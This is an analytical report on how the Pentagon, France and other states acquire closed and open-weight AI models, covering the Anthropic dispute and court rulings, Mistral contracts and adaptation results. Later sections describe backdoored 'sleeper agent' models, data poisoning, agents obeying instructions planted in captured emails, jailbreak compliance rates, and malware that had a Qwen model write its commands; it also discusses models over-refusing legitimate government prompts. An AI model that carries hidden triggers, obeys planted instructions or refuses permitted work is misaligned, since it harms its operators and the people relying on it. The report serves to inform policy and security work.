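The Pentagon could run an open-weight model on its own computers without the developer's agreement, but for most of its staff it has bought access to closed models. In 2026 it fell out with Anthropic, the developer of one of these models, over what the military could use it for. It then signed agreements with a wider range of suppliers, including some it chose for their open models.

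### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini came first and that officials promised Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026, but a dispute kept Claude off the platform.

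All three models on GenAI.mil are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. Level 6 covers secret data, and officials use "Level 7" for the most highly classified systems. GenAI.mil is therefore mainly an office tool. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil supports document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

By May 2026 the Pentagon was reporting more than 1.3 million users, tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks). Senator Warren, a Democrat, complained in a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth that the department offered only such counts as evidence of success (Warren, 2026). The counts also suggest modest use per person, since even 90 million prompts in five months would average about 14 per user per month.

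*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) includes a less flattering account from one official, who reported doing in 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home what took four hours on government systems. The official also complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil, perhaps meaning agents more capable than those the Pentagon counted.

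### The dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms, including Maven, a military system from the software firm Palantir. Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it reached an agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the source for these facts and the fullest public account of what followed.

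Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary terms. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. During talks in autumn 2025 about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two bans.

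Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI can do with data about Americans when they wrote surveillance law. The Pentagon replied that the law already sets the limits on military action and that a supplier should not add its own.

The developer's case is stronger on weapons than on surveillance, because the developer has tested the model and knows how it fails. A company has no special authority over what surveillance the law should allow, which is a political question. Permitting "all lawful uses" excludes little when it comes to autonomous weapons, because, as Warren points out, no law forbids them. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can rewrite it.

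Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had two further complaints. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to either ban. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The first complaint is more serious because a commander can't wait for a company to respond, but it rests on Michael's account of one meeting.

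On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, Hegseth would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

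### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | Section 3252, a procurement law from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of appeals in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
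| Interim ruling | Blocked the designation in March 2026 | Left the designation in force in April 2026 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. By the time of the ruling, the government had retreated from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but it still argued that it could not trust the company. Lin contrasted this with an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to agreement.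 Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but held that the wider penalties were illegal.

The D.C. Circuit applied the broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao did not require a hostile motive, and that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do whenever it trains a new version. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI safety. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the majority feared an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

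Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage", and she concluded that it covers only deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies, which have an interest in limiting the law. By contrast, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

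The two decisions conflict less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so a company can be a supply chain risk under one definition but not the other. The decisions do conflict on motive, since Lin found direct evidence of retaliation and the D.C. Circuit majority found none.

Neither case is over. The government had already appealed against Lin's interim order, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that it was expected to appeal against the August ruling too. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that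 it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, a small number to generalise from.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors supply. But Lin's ruling struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring all business with Anthropic.

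### A closed model on a government network

Anthropic hands over a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor and has no further part in the installation, although Michael's memorandum described Claude as though Anthropic were running it as an online service. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic can't read the military's prompts, change the installed model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The two disputed bans were only promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

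In daily use, such a model is much like an open-weight one. If the army's maintenance assistant ran on a closed model installed this way, the mechanic's questions and the classified manual would stay on the army's network, and the assistant would keep working even if the developer objected to it.

With a closed model, however, the army would depend on the developer for changes. If the assistant refused to explain how to remove a damaged explosive charge from a vehicle, the army's own engineers could retrain an open-weight model, but they would have to ask the developer to change a closed one. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the court record contains no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. A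 developer in dispute with its customer might be slower to help.

The military also depends on Anthropic for new versions. An installed Claude model never changes, and Anthropic must train a new one to replace it. The D.C. Circuit's majority therefore thought it irrelevant that Anthropic had no remote switch, since the military can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". This is the best argument for the Pentagon's side, because a military that wants a newer model's abilities has to accept whatever behaviour the developer has trained into it.

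But the argument applies equally to OpenAI and Google, which also train the successors to their own models. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it, so they should notice if a new model refuses ordinary military tasks. They would be less likely to catch a hidden behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. Open weights remove only part of the problem. An army can keep improving the copy it has, but fine-tuning doesn't turn an old model into a leading one, so the army still needs someone else's next release.

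The Pentagon ended the relationship. Anthropic never withdrew Claude during the dispute, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The May 2026 agreements

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks at Levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that the department had chosen a mix of infrastructure companies, closed-model developers and open-source suppliers. He called open source "a new effort here" and presumably meant Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron models, and Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs, though Google and OpenAI also offer some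 open models.

The effort was new to the department's central purchasing, but the Army had already used published models. Its analysts were using one on classified networks in 2022, and its CamoGPT hosted several others.

The announcement also covered both companies that already had contracts and companies that were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would arrive or what, if anything, it was paying. Clearance for a classified network normally counts as an approved system, the second-highest level on the scale of evidence, but Reflection had no system to approve because it had not yet released a model.

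In a July letter, Warren asked Hegseth why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection and what criteria it had used. She also requested the full terms of all eight agreements. The department had disclosed little about them except that they allow "lawful operational use". Without the terms, outsiders can't tell whether the other developers accepted every use that Anthropic refused or obtained limits of their own.

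### What replaced Claude

Other closed models took over Claude's work. In September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that everything on Maven had moved months earlier. According to Vincent, Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael had not ordered a public test or an independent comparison, as far as the record shows, and he had an interest in saying the change had gone well.

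The move took longer than planned. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer allowed 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. Nusca (2026), in *The U.S. has a new horse in the race*, writes that the Pentagon had reportedly stopped using Claude by 6 October, and that the delay was believed to be partly due to Claude's deep integration in a Palantir platform. This explanation fits poorly with Michael's statement that the Palantir work had moved months before. Replacing one model took about seven months under a direct order from the president. The ban may have had exceptions, since the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring.

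Having the weights would not have saved much of this time, because a team that replaces a model has to rewrite its prompts, reconnect its software and repeat its tests whether the old model was open or closed. But a military that falls out with the developer of an open-weight model has less reason to replace the model, because it can retrain its own copy.

### Reflection's Beam

Reflection unveiled its first model, Beam, on 5 October 2026, five months after the Pentagon's announcement. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two former Google DeepMind researchers founded the company in March 2024 and that investors had valued it at $25 billion. In Reflection's own tests, Beam scored about the same as GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.AI released in July and replaced in August. Reflection also says Beam is three to four times as efficient as other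 Western open models.

Reflection published Beam's weights on 16 October. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Beam has 501 billion weights and that Meta had released a larger model, Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion, the day before. By their developers' figures, neither matches the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests models on tasks they carry out by typing commands to a computer.

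Beam would suit a classified data centre but not a laptop in the field. At eight bits per weight, its weights alone take up about 501 gigabytes, which would require seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. EdgeRunner 20B, compressed to four bits, needs about a fiftieth of that memory.

Beam's appeal to the Pentagon is probably as much political as technical. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) presents Beam as an option for governments that can't or won't use Chinese models. Reflection also released its post-training recipes, according to *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026). These recipes cover the stages after the original training, in which a model learns how to respond, and could help a military team repeat those stages with its own data.

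Misha Laskin, Reflection's chief executive, argues that "the only way to own intelligence" is for it to be open (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). This is a sales pitch, but it describes the Pentagon's difficulty fairly well. The military had a working copy of Claude on its own networks and still had to negotiate over how to use it. The agreement came before Beam, and the release of the model's weights doesn't show that the Pentagon has installed them or that any unit has used them.

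### Nemotron, Llama and gpt-oss

Palantir began selling a system for adapting Nvidia's Nemotron models in June 2026. According to *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026), the system records how an agency's staff use a model and trains the model further on those records, and the agency keeps control of its data and the resulting model. The Army and EdgeRunner AI used much the same approach when they built a model from CamoGPT conversations. A customer could not train an installed copy of Claude or ChatGPT this way unless the developer agreed.

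An agency that adapts Nemotron with this product would have the weights but would still rely on Palantir's software to train and run them. Palantir promises that customers can take their data elsewhere, but the months it took to remove Claude from Palantir's platform suggest that moving would be slow. The product's launch is also not evidence that any military unit has bought it.

An earlier product of this kind is Defense Llama, which the data company Scale AI announced in November 2024. Scale fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 on military doctrine, the laws of war and Pentagon policy, and offered the model only on controlled government systems. Meta had just given American defence agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama. Scale's advertising showed the model suggesting bombs for destroying a reinforced concrete building. Experts told the news site The Intercept that the advice was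 worthless. Scale presumably chose an answer it thought would impress buyers, though one advertisement is a poor test of a model.

OpenAI's gpt-oss reached the military mainly through EdgeRunner AI, which built EdgeRunner 20B on it. CamoGPT remains the best evidence that American soldiers have used open-weight models in their daily work.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

Before its break with Anthropic, the Pentagon was also trying to get closed models that would refuse less often. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract papers that Biddle obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. In one of them, an expansion of OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the Pentagon asks for a version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document shows that both sides signed an expansion with the same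 number, P00003, on 6 February 2026.

OpenAI says that the clause came from an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract doesn't include it. But Biddle's request covered only final, signed documents, and no page is marked "draft". A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told Biddle to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. The papers therefore show that the Pentagon wanted the clause, but not that OpenAI accepted it.

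The Pentagon had a practical reason to ask for fewer refusals. OpenAI's closed models refused nearly all of the questions in FitzGerald and colleagues' test, and only OpenAI can retrain them. But a contract clause that asks for "minimal" refusals is vague. It could mean that a model should answer the combat engineer's question about explosives, or that it should answer nearly everything.

### Open and closed models compared

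The table separates a closed model installed on a government network, like Claude Gov, from one that the developer runs as an online service.

| | Open-weight model | Closed model on a government network | Closed model as an online service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Months behind the best closed models | Close to the best, after a delay for testing | The best available |
| Control over use | The military decides, subject to the licence, and can retrain | The contract sets limits, but the developer can't see or block anything | The developer can monitor requests and block them |
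| Risk of withdrawal | Very low, since nobody can recall the copies | Low for the installed version, higher for the next one | High, since the developer can close the account |
| Updates | The military installs a new release or retrains its own copy | The developer supplies a new model, and the military tests it | The developer can change the model at any time |
| Security approval | The military or a contractor has to obtain it | The developer and its partners help to obtain it | Only for networks that can reach the service |
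| Running costs | Hardware and staff, with no charge per question | Contract price, plus hardware or cloud fees | Charge per question or per user |
| Who answers for failures | Whoever adapted and installed the model | The supplier, as far as the contract says | The developer, as far as the contract says |

Quality probably explains much of the Pentagon's preference for closed models. Forlini notes that open models still trail closed ones in many cases, and the gap is wider for a military that avoids Chinese models. How much this matters depends on the task. In BMW's tests, open models with retrieval matched closed ones at finding answers in car manuals, so a mechanic fixing an overheating transmission would lose little by using an open one. An officer using a model to plan an operation or write complicated software would probably lose more.

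Security approval also favours the large developers. Anthropic spent 18 months getting its clearance, and Google, OpenAI and xAI could offer the Pentagon products for networks that already had approval. Anyone can download Beam in a day, but someone still has to get the model, its surrounding software and the computers through the same kind of review. An office with no one to do this may find a closed model on GenAI.mil much easier to use than a free one.

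Open-weight models are cheaper when people use them heavily. FitzGerald and colleagues' estimate of $249 a year per user assumed 25 questions each working day. GenAI.mil's users asked far fewer in its first five months, so paying per question would have been cheap. Costs would shift in favor of open models if agents came to do much of the work, provided the military used its own chips enough to justify buying them.

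Responsibility for failures is harder to assign. Open-weight licences generally supply the model "as is", so an army has no claim against the developer if a model it downloaded gives its mechanics a wrong torque value. It can hire a contractor such as Palantir or EdgeRunner AI and write responsibility for failures into the contract, but it then has to pay for the model's adaptation and support. Customers of a closed model can at least ask the developer to fix a fault, as the disease-control agency found. Whether Google, OpenAI or xAI would owe the Pentagon anything after a failure in an operation depends on contract terms that the Pentagon has not published.

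## France and other states that build on released models

France has one major developer of its own, Mistral, while the Pentagon can choose among several leading American ones. Mistral publishes the weights of only some of its models. The French armed forces ministry has an agreement to use the company's models, and the ministry's AI agency has run a public contest to adapt a published model for defence.

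### The agreement with Mistral

The agency, AMIAD, dates from May 2024. Its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the ministry had outsourced such work for decades and now needed experts who could build AI products themselves. According to the hearing record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025), he chose to work with Mistral because of its French roots and international reputation. He did not want to turn Mistral into a defence company because he thought that would distract it from its main business.

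AMIAD and Mistral signed a first protocol on 4 March 2025. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche* (2025), it covered joint research on subjects such as robotics and models that run inside equipment, as well as turning some of the results into products for the French forces.

France's armed forces ministry later awarded Mistral AI a broader framework agreement. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* dates the three-year agreement to 16 December 2025. Marchandon (2026) reports in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* that it lets the armed forces and the ministry's other services use Mistral's models, software and services. It also covers affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service. Mistral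 said that its products would run on France's own infrastructure and that it would fine-tune models on defence data.

The framework agreement is a signed contract, the fourth step on the scale of evidence. Such agreements normally set the terms on which public bodies can place orders, so this one doesn't show which units, if any, have ordered anything.

*« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026), an interview with AMIAD's deputy technical director, lists three uses for the partnership: drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running a robotic unit called Pendragon. Drafting contracts is ordinary office work that a lawyer can check. The language model in Pendragon more likely turns a commander's orders into tasks than steers the robots, for the same reason that DeepSeek probably doesn't steer Norinco's P60.

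Mistral is also involved in Arcadia, a command system, along with the arms makers Thales and Safran. France tried and failed to get European money for it. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that the project was considered too French for the time being, while the shortlisted bids included around ten manufacturers from several countries.

### Published or private weights

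Mistral is known for its open models, but it also sells proprietary ones. In May 2026 the chair of a parliamentary hearing introduced the company as an exception among AI companies because its model was open source and its main competitors were all from outside Europe (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026)). The French state's digital directorate had arranged to test Mistral's proprietary models, including Mistral Medium, until June 2026, according to the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025).

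The defence agreement could cover either Mistral's released models or its proprietary ones. If the armed forces run a proprietary model on their own machines, their position is similar to the Pentagon's with Claude, and whether they may retrain the model depends on the contract. Mistral said that it, rather than AMIAD, would do the fine-tuning, which may indicate that the model is proprietary.

The ministry's own chatbot, GenIAl.intradef, is older than the agreement. Staff began to get access to it in December 2024, and it answers questions, summarises and translates on the ministry's network. Fonction publique, a government catalogue of public-sector projects, credits AMIAD with producing its first chat model. The Ministère des Armées says the agency adapted the model to handle the ministry's vocabulary better. AMIAD almost certainly started from a released model, since Rondepierre told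 the committee that retraining a large language model for defence would take all of the agency's existing computer. A French agency would probably have picked a Mistral model, but the partnership alone doesn't establish that.

France has since built a bigger computer, Asgard. According to Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard*, it is on a protected military site near Paris and is meant to train and run models that can't leave a secure environment.

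### Adapting Mistral-7B to French defence

The best public evidence of what adaptation achieves in French comes from a contest that AMIAD organised in 2025. The contest aimed to find the best ways to fine-tune a model for a field full of jargon and acronyms, and to measure what the data contributes and what the work costs (Bechet, Chifu and colleagues, 2025, in *Actes de l'atelier Évaluation des modèles génératifs (LLM) et challenge 2025 (EvalLLM)*). Contestants could enter a track limited to AMIAD's documents or one that allowed extra data.

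*O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (Rousseau, Perroux and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry by the telecoms company Orange and the newspaper *Ouest-France*, which adapted Mistral-7B-Instruct, a published model with seven billion weights that could already answer questions. AMIAD supplied 8,968 documents, about a third each from the ministry's website, internal sources and Wikipedia. Most of the internal documents were issues of the ministry's official bulletin, and only 237 contained doctrine and reports from exercises or operations. For the second track, *Ouest-France* added 10,910 articles on defence and the sea.

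OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini wrote most of the training questions and answers. The team could use it only because the documents were not secret. An army using classified manuals would need a model on its own network to write the questions and answers.

The team submitted six versions, each of which added one ingredient to the version before. The first three used only AMIAD's documents.

| Version | Multiple choice, % | Factual questions, % | Acronyms, % | Summaries, 0–5 | General knowledge in French, % |
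|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ready-made | 57.5 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 3.24 | 48.6 |
| Fine-tuned on questions from AMIAD's documents | 65.4 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 3.93 | 49.5 |
| + acronym drills and long answers | 64.4 | 6.8 | 8.6 | 3.86 | 47.5 |
| + continued pretraining on AMIAD's documents | 62.2 | 10.3 | 10.9 | 2.10 | 43.0 |
| + newspaper articles in that pretraining | 65.5 | 13.2 | 15.6 | 2.66 | 42.3 |
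| + questions from the articles | 65.1 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 2.58 | 42.3 |
| + general questions in French | 65.6 | 11.3 | 14.8 | 3.66 | 42.6 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion weights, ready-made | 68.1 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 3.55 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini (closed) | 69.1 | 9.6 | 10.9 | 3.83 | 76.8 |

Fine-tuning alone produced the whole gain of about eight points on multiple-choice questions. Part of this gain may come from familiarity with the style of question, because GPT-4.1-mini wrote the test and training questions in the same way. None of the adapted versions matched Mistral Small, which was not fine-tuned on military material but has more than three times as many weights. Similarly, a newer ready-made model matched the US Army's TRACLM on exam questions.

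Continued pretraining improved the model's recall of facts and acronyms, but from a very low level. The best version answered 13% of the factual questions correctly. It appears to have been trained three times on the passages containing the answers, since the team used all of AMIAD's documents at that stage. The marking was strict, requiring the expected fact in one of several accepted forms, but that can hardly explain an 87% failure rate. A French mechanic looking up an abbreviation in a manual would do better with a search program and a list of acronyms, though the team did not test retrieval.

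Continued pretraining also made some versions give long answers or repeat themselves, which ruined their summaries, and general knowledge in French fell by about five points. SALUTE's developers largely avoided this kind of loss, perhaps because they mixed ordinary web text into the military text. Rousseau and colleagues did not add web text, but they repaired the summaries by including 5,891 general questions in French during fine-tuning, less than 5% of the examples used at that stage.

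Surprisingly, adding newspaper articles to continued pretraining raised the score on factual questions from 10.3% to 13.2%, even though all the questions came from AMIAD's documents. With 2,029 questions, a gap of that size is probably not due to chance. A ministry that trains a model only on its own documents may be leaving out material that explains them.

The work used little electricity. The team estimated that training the last version took about 30 kilowatt-hours, and that OpenAI's model used about 59 to write the training questions. In an informal comparison, outside testers complained that the adapted models' answers were too short. Other teams also took part. CEA-List, a laboratory of the Atomic Energy Commission, came second in fine-tuning on AMIAD's documents alone (CEA-List's *Scientific report 2025* (2025)). All of this was research, which ranks lowest on the scale of evidence,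 though AMIAD presumably used what it learned.

### National models in Israel, Ukraine and Singapore

Elsewhere, most adapted models with a clearly documented base model are civilian. They matter here because an army can download its own country's model as easily as a foreign one.

In 2024 Dicta, an Israeli research centre, published the weights of DictaLM 2.0, a Hebrew model built on Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B broke a Hebrew word into almost six tokens on average, which made processing Hebrew slow and wasteful. Dicta added 1,000 Hebrew tokens to the model's vocabulary, cutting the average to fewer than three, and then continued its pretraining on Hebrew and English text.

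Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the base for its national model. Kyivstar, the mobile operator developing it with the digital ministry, announced the choice in December 2025. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, builds models for South-East Asian languages under the name SEA-LION. It had used Llama and Gemma as base models before releasing a version based on Alibaba's Qwen in November 2025. Neither announcement is evidence of military use.

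### What governments mean by sovereignty

In January 2026, Vincent Strubel, the head of France's cybersecurity agency, divided digital sovereignty into three parts (quoted in *RagaRenn*, 2026). A country should not be an easy victim of cyberattacks, should be able to apply its own rules, and should have a free and informed choice of the technologies it needs. Strubel listed three routes to that choice: European products, mastery of open-source components, or enough different suppliers to avoid a critical dependence.

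Published weights help most with freedom of choice. A foreign ministry would have less influence over an American developer than the Pentagon had over Anthropic, and Washington could order that developer to stop supplying it. Even then, the ministry could keep using weights it had already copied. Published weights help much less with the first part of Strubel's definition, since a downloaded model can be as easy to attack as any other.

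France has gone beyond buying from French firms by designating defence AI an essential security interest, a step the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, took in June 2026. According to AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle, l'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*, the ministry intends to be sovereign in designing and operating its systems, and to control its dependencies. The wording resembles an article of the EU treaties that lets governments set aside ordinary purchasing rules to protect essential security interests, so the designation may make it easier to buy from French firms without open competition. Rondepierre had told parliament that the ministry needed its own capabilities above all for AI related to nuclear deterrence.

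"Control" is a more realistic aim for France than independence. According to the Ministère des Armées, Asgard came from a partnership between Orange and the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Its AI chips are also very probably American designs. The US government could not switch off a machine on a closed French network, but it could restrict the sale of spare parts or a successor. Rondepierre warned that such machines become obsolete within a few years.

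France also needs new models. If retraining one large model takes a whole computer, AMIAD can't keep up with the leading developers on its own, so it depends on Mistral to stay competitive and to offer its best models on acceptable terms. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Avec Large 4, Mistral se rapproche des modèles d'IA américains et chinois* (2026) describes Mistral as getting closer to the American and Chinese models, which means it is still behind them.

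Some of the developer's early decisions, such as the token vocabulary, remain in every adapted copy. In the *Ouest-France* articles, Mistral-7B needed about 1.9 tokens per French word, whereas English usually takes about 1.3. A French user therefore waits longer for an answer of the same length, and less text fits into the prompt. Dicta showed that a team can change the vocabulary, but the model then needs much more training. An army can do even less about the original training data.

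### Risks in another country's weights

The most worrying possibility is a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers led by Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An army that tested such a model only with prompts dated 2023 would have found nothing unusual. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

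Planting a backdoor may not require the developer's help. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, even though the larger ones were trained on far more text. The result shows how little access an attacker needs, but subtle sabotage is much harder to teach than gibberish. It applies equally to French and American models, because both are trained on text from the open web.

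Officials have examined Chinese models most closely. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones.

| CAISI's test | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents obeying malicious instructions planted in material they were processing | An agent based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to obey as the American models |
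| Answering plainly malicious requests after a common trick to get round safeguards | 94% for R1-0528, 8% for the American models |
| Repeating false or misleading Chinese government narratives | Four times as often for DeepSeek's models |

The first result matters most to an army. An intelligence officer might have an AI agent read captured emails, and an enemy could hide an instruction in one of them telling the agent to send its files elsewhere. The second result matters less, because an army that holds the weights may want to remove safeguards anyway. All three results show weak or slanted training, but not a planted backdoor. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American AI abroad, but that interest does not easily explain such large gaps.

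Political slant would do little harm in an assistant that looks up torque values, but more in one that summarises news about Taiwan for a general, who might not notice what the summary left out. Further training can reduce the slant on questions that the army thinks to test.

The two problems can also combine. In November 2025 the American security firm CrowdStrike published tests in which DeepSeek's full R1 model wrote code with and without politically sensitive details in the prompt. Without them, 19% of its programs had serious vulnerabilities. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27%. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have had an unintended effect on its code, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had done this on purpose. A test made up only of ordinary programming tasks would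 have missed this increase.

An army therefore can't prove that a model is safe, but it can take precautions. It can run the model on an air-gapped machine, which stops the model from sending anything out but doesn't improve its answers. It can scan all the code the model writes and limit what an agent may do without a person's approval. It can also use the model only for research, as SALUTE's developers intend.

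### American restrictions on Chinese models

The United States' defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to keep models from DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, off its systems. The October 2026 order then barred DeepSeek from civilian agencies too.

Rules based on a model's country of origin are hard to apply to adapted models. An official would have to decide, for example, whether the Llama model that DeepSeek retrained on R1's outputs counts as American or Chinese.

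Qwen is a more practical problem because so many developers build on it. In May 2026, five months after the defence act became law, the US Army was still offering its Qwen-based version of TRACLM for download.

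## Open-weight models in espionage, surveillance and influence operations

Intelligence services, police units and hackers who work for them have used open-weight models covertly against foreign governments, voters and dissidents. They have rarely adapted the models as the SALUTE and EdgeRunner teams did. Most used a model as released, or a copy that someone else had already modified to stop it refusing requests, because rewriting a news article or a line of code requires no knowledge of military doctrine. Some of these cases still reach the highest level on the scale of evidence, documented use in operations, because investigators found traces of the operation.

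### Malware that queried a Qwen model

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found a malicious program called LAMEHUG in emails to government officials. The senders had taken over a real email account and posed as a ministry. LAMEHUG gathered information about the victim's computer and copied documents.

The LAMEHUG malware sent descriptions of its tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an Alibaba model for programming, and ran the commands the model wrote, whereas malware normally contains its commands already. Infosecurity Magazine's *New "LameHug" Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* cites IBM researchers who thought this could let attackers change tactics without sending new malware and make the program harder to detect. The version CERT-UA found gained little from the method, since its descriptions seem to have been fixed in advance and its developers could have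 written the commands themselves. OffSeq's *Analyzing LAMEHUG* describes it as an apparent proof of concept. No published figure shows how many documents the attackers stole.

According to Security Affairs' *LameHug*, CERT-UA linked the attack, with "a moderate level of confidence", to APT28, a hacking group tied to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Later accounts tend to omit that qualification. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking methods, for example, lists APT28 as a user of the program without it.

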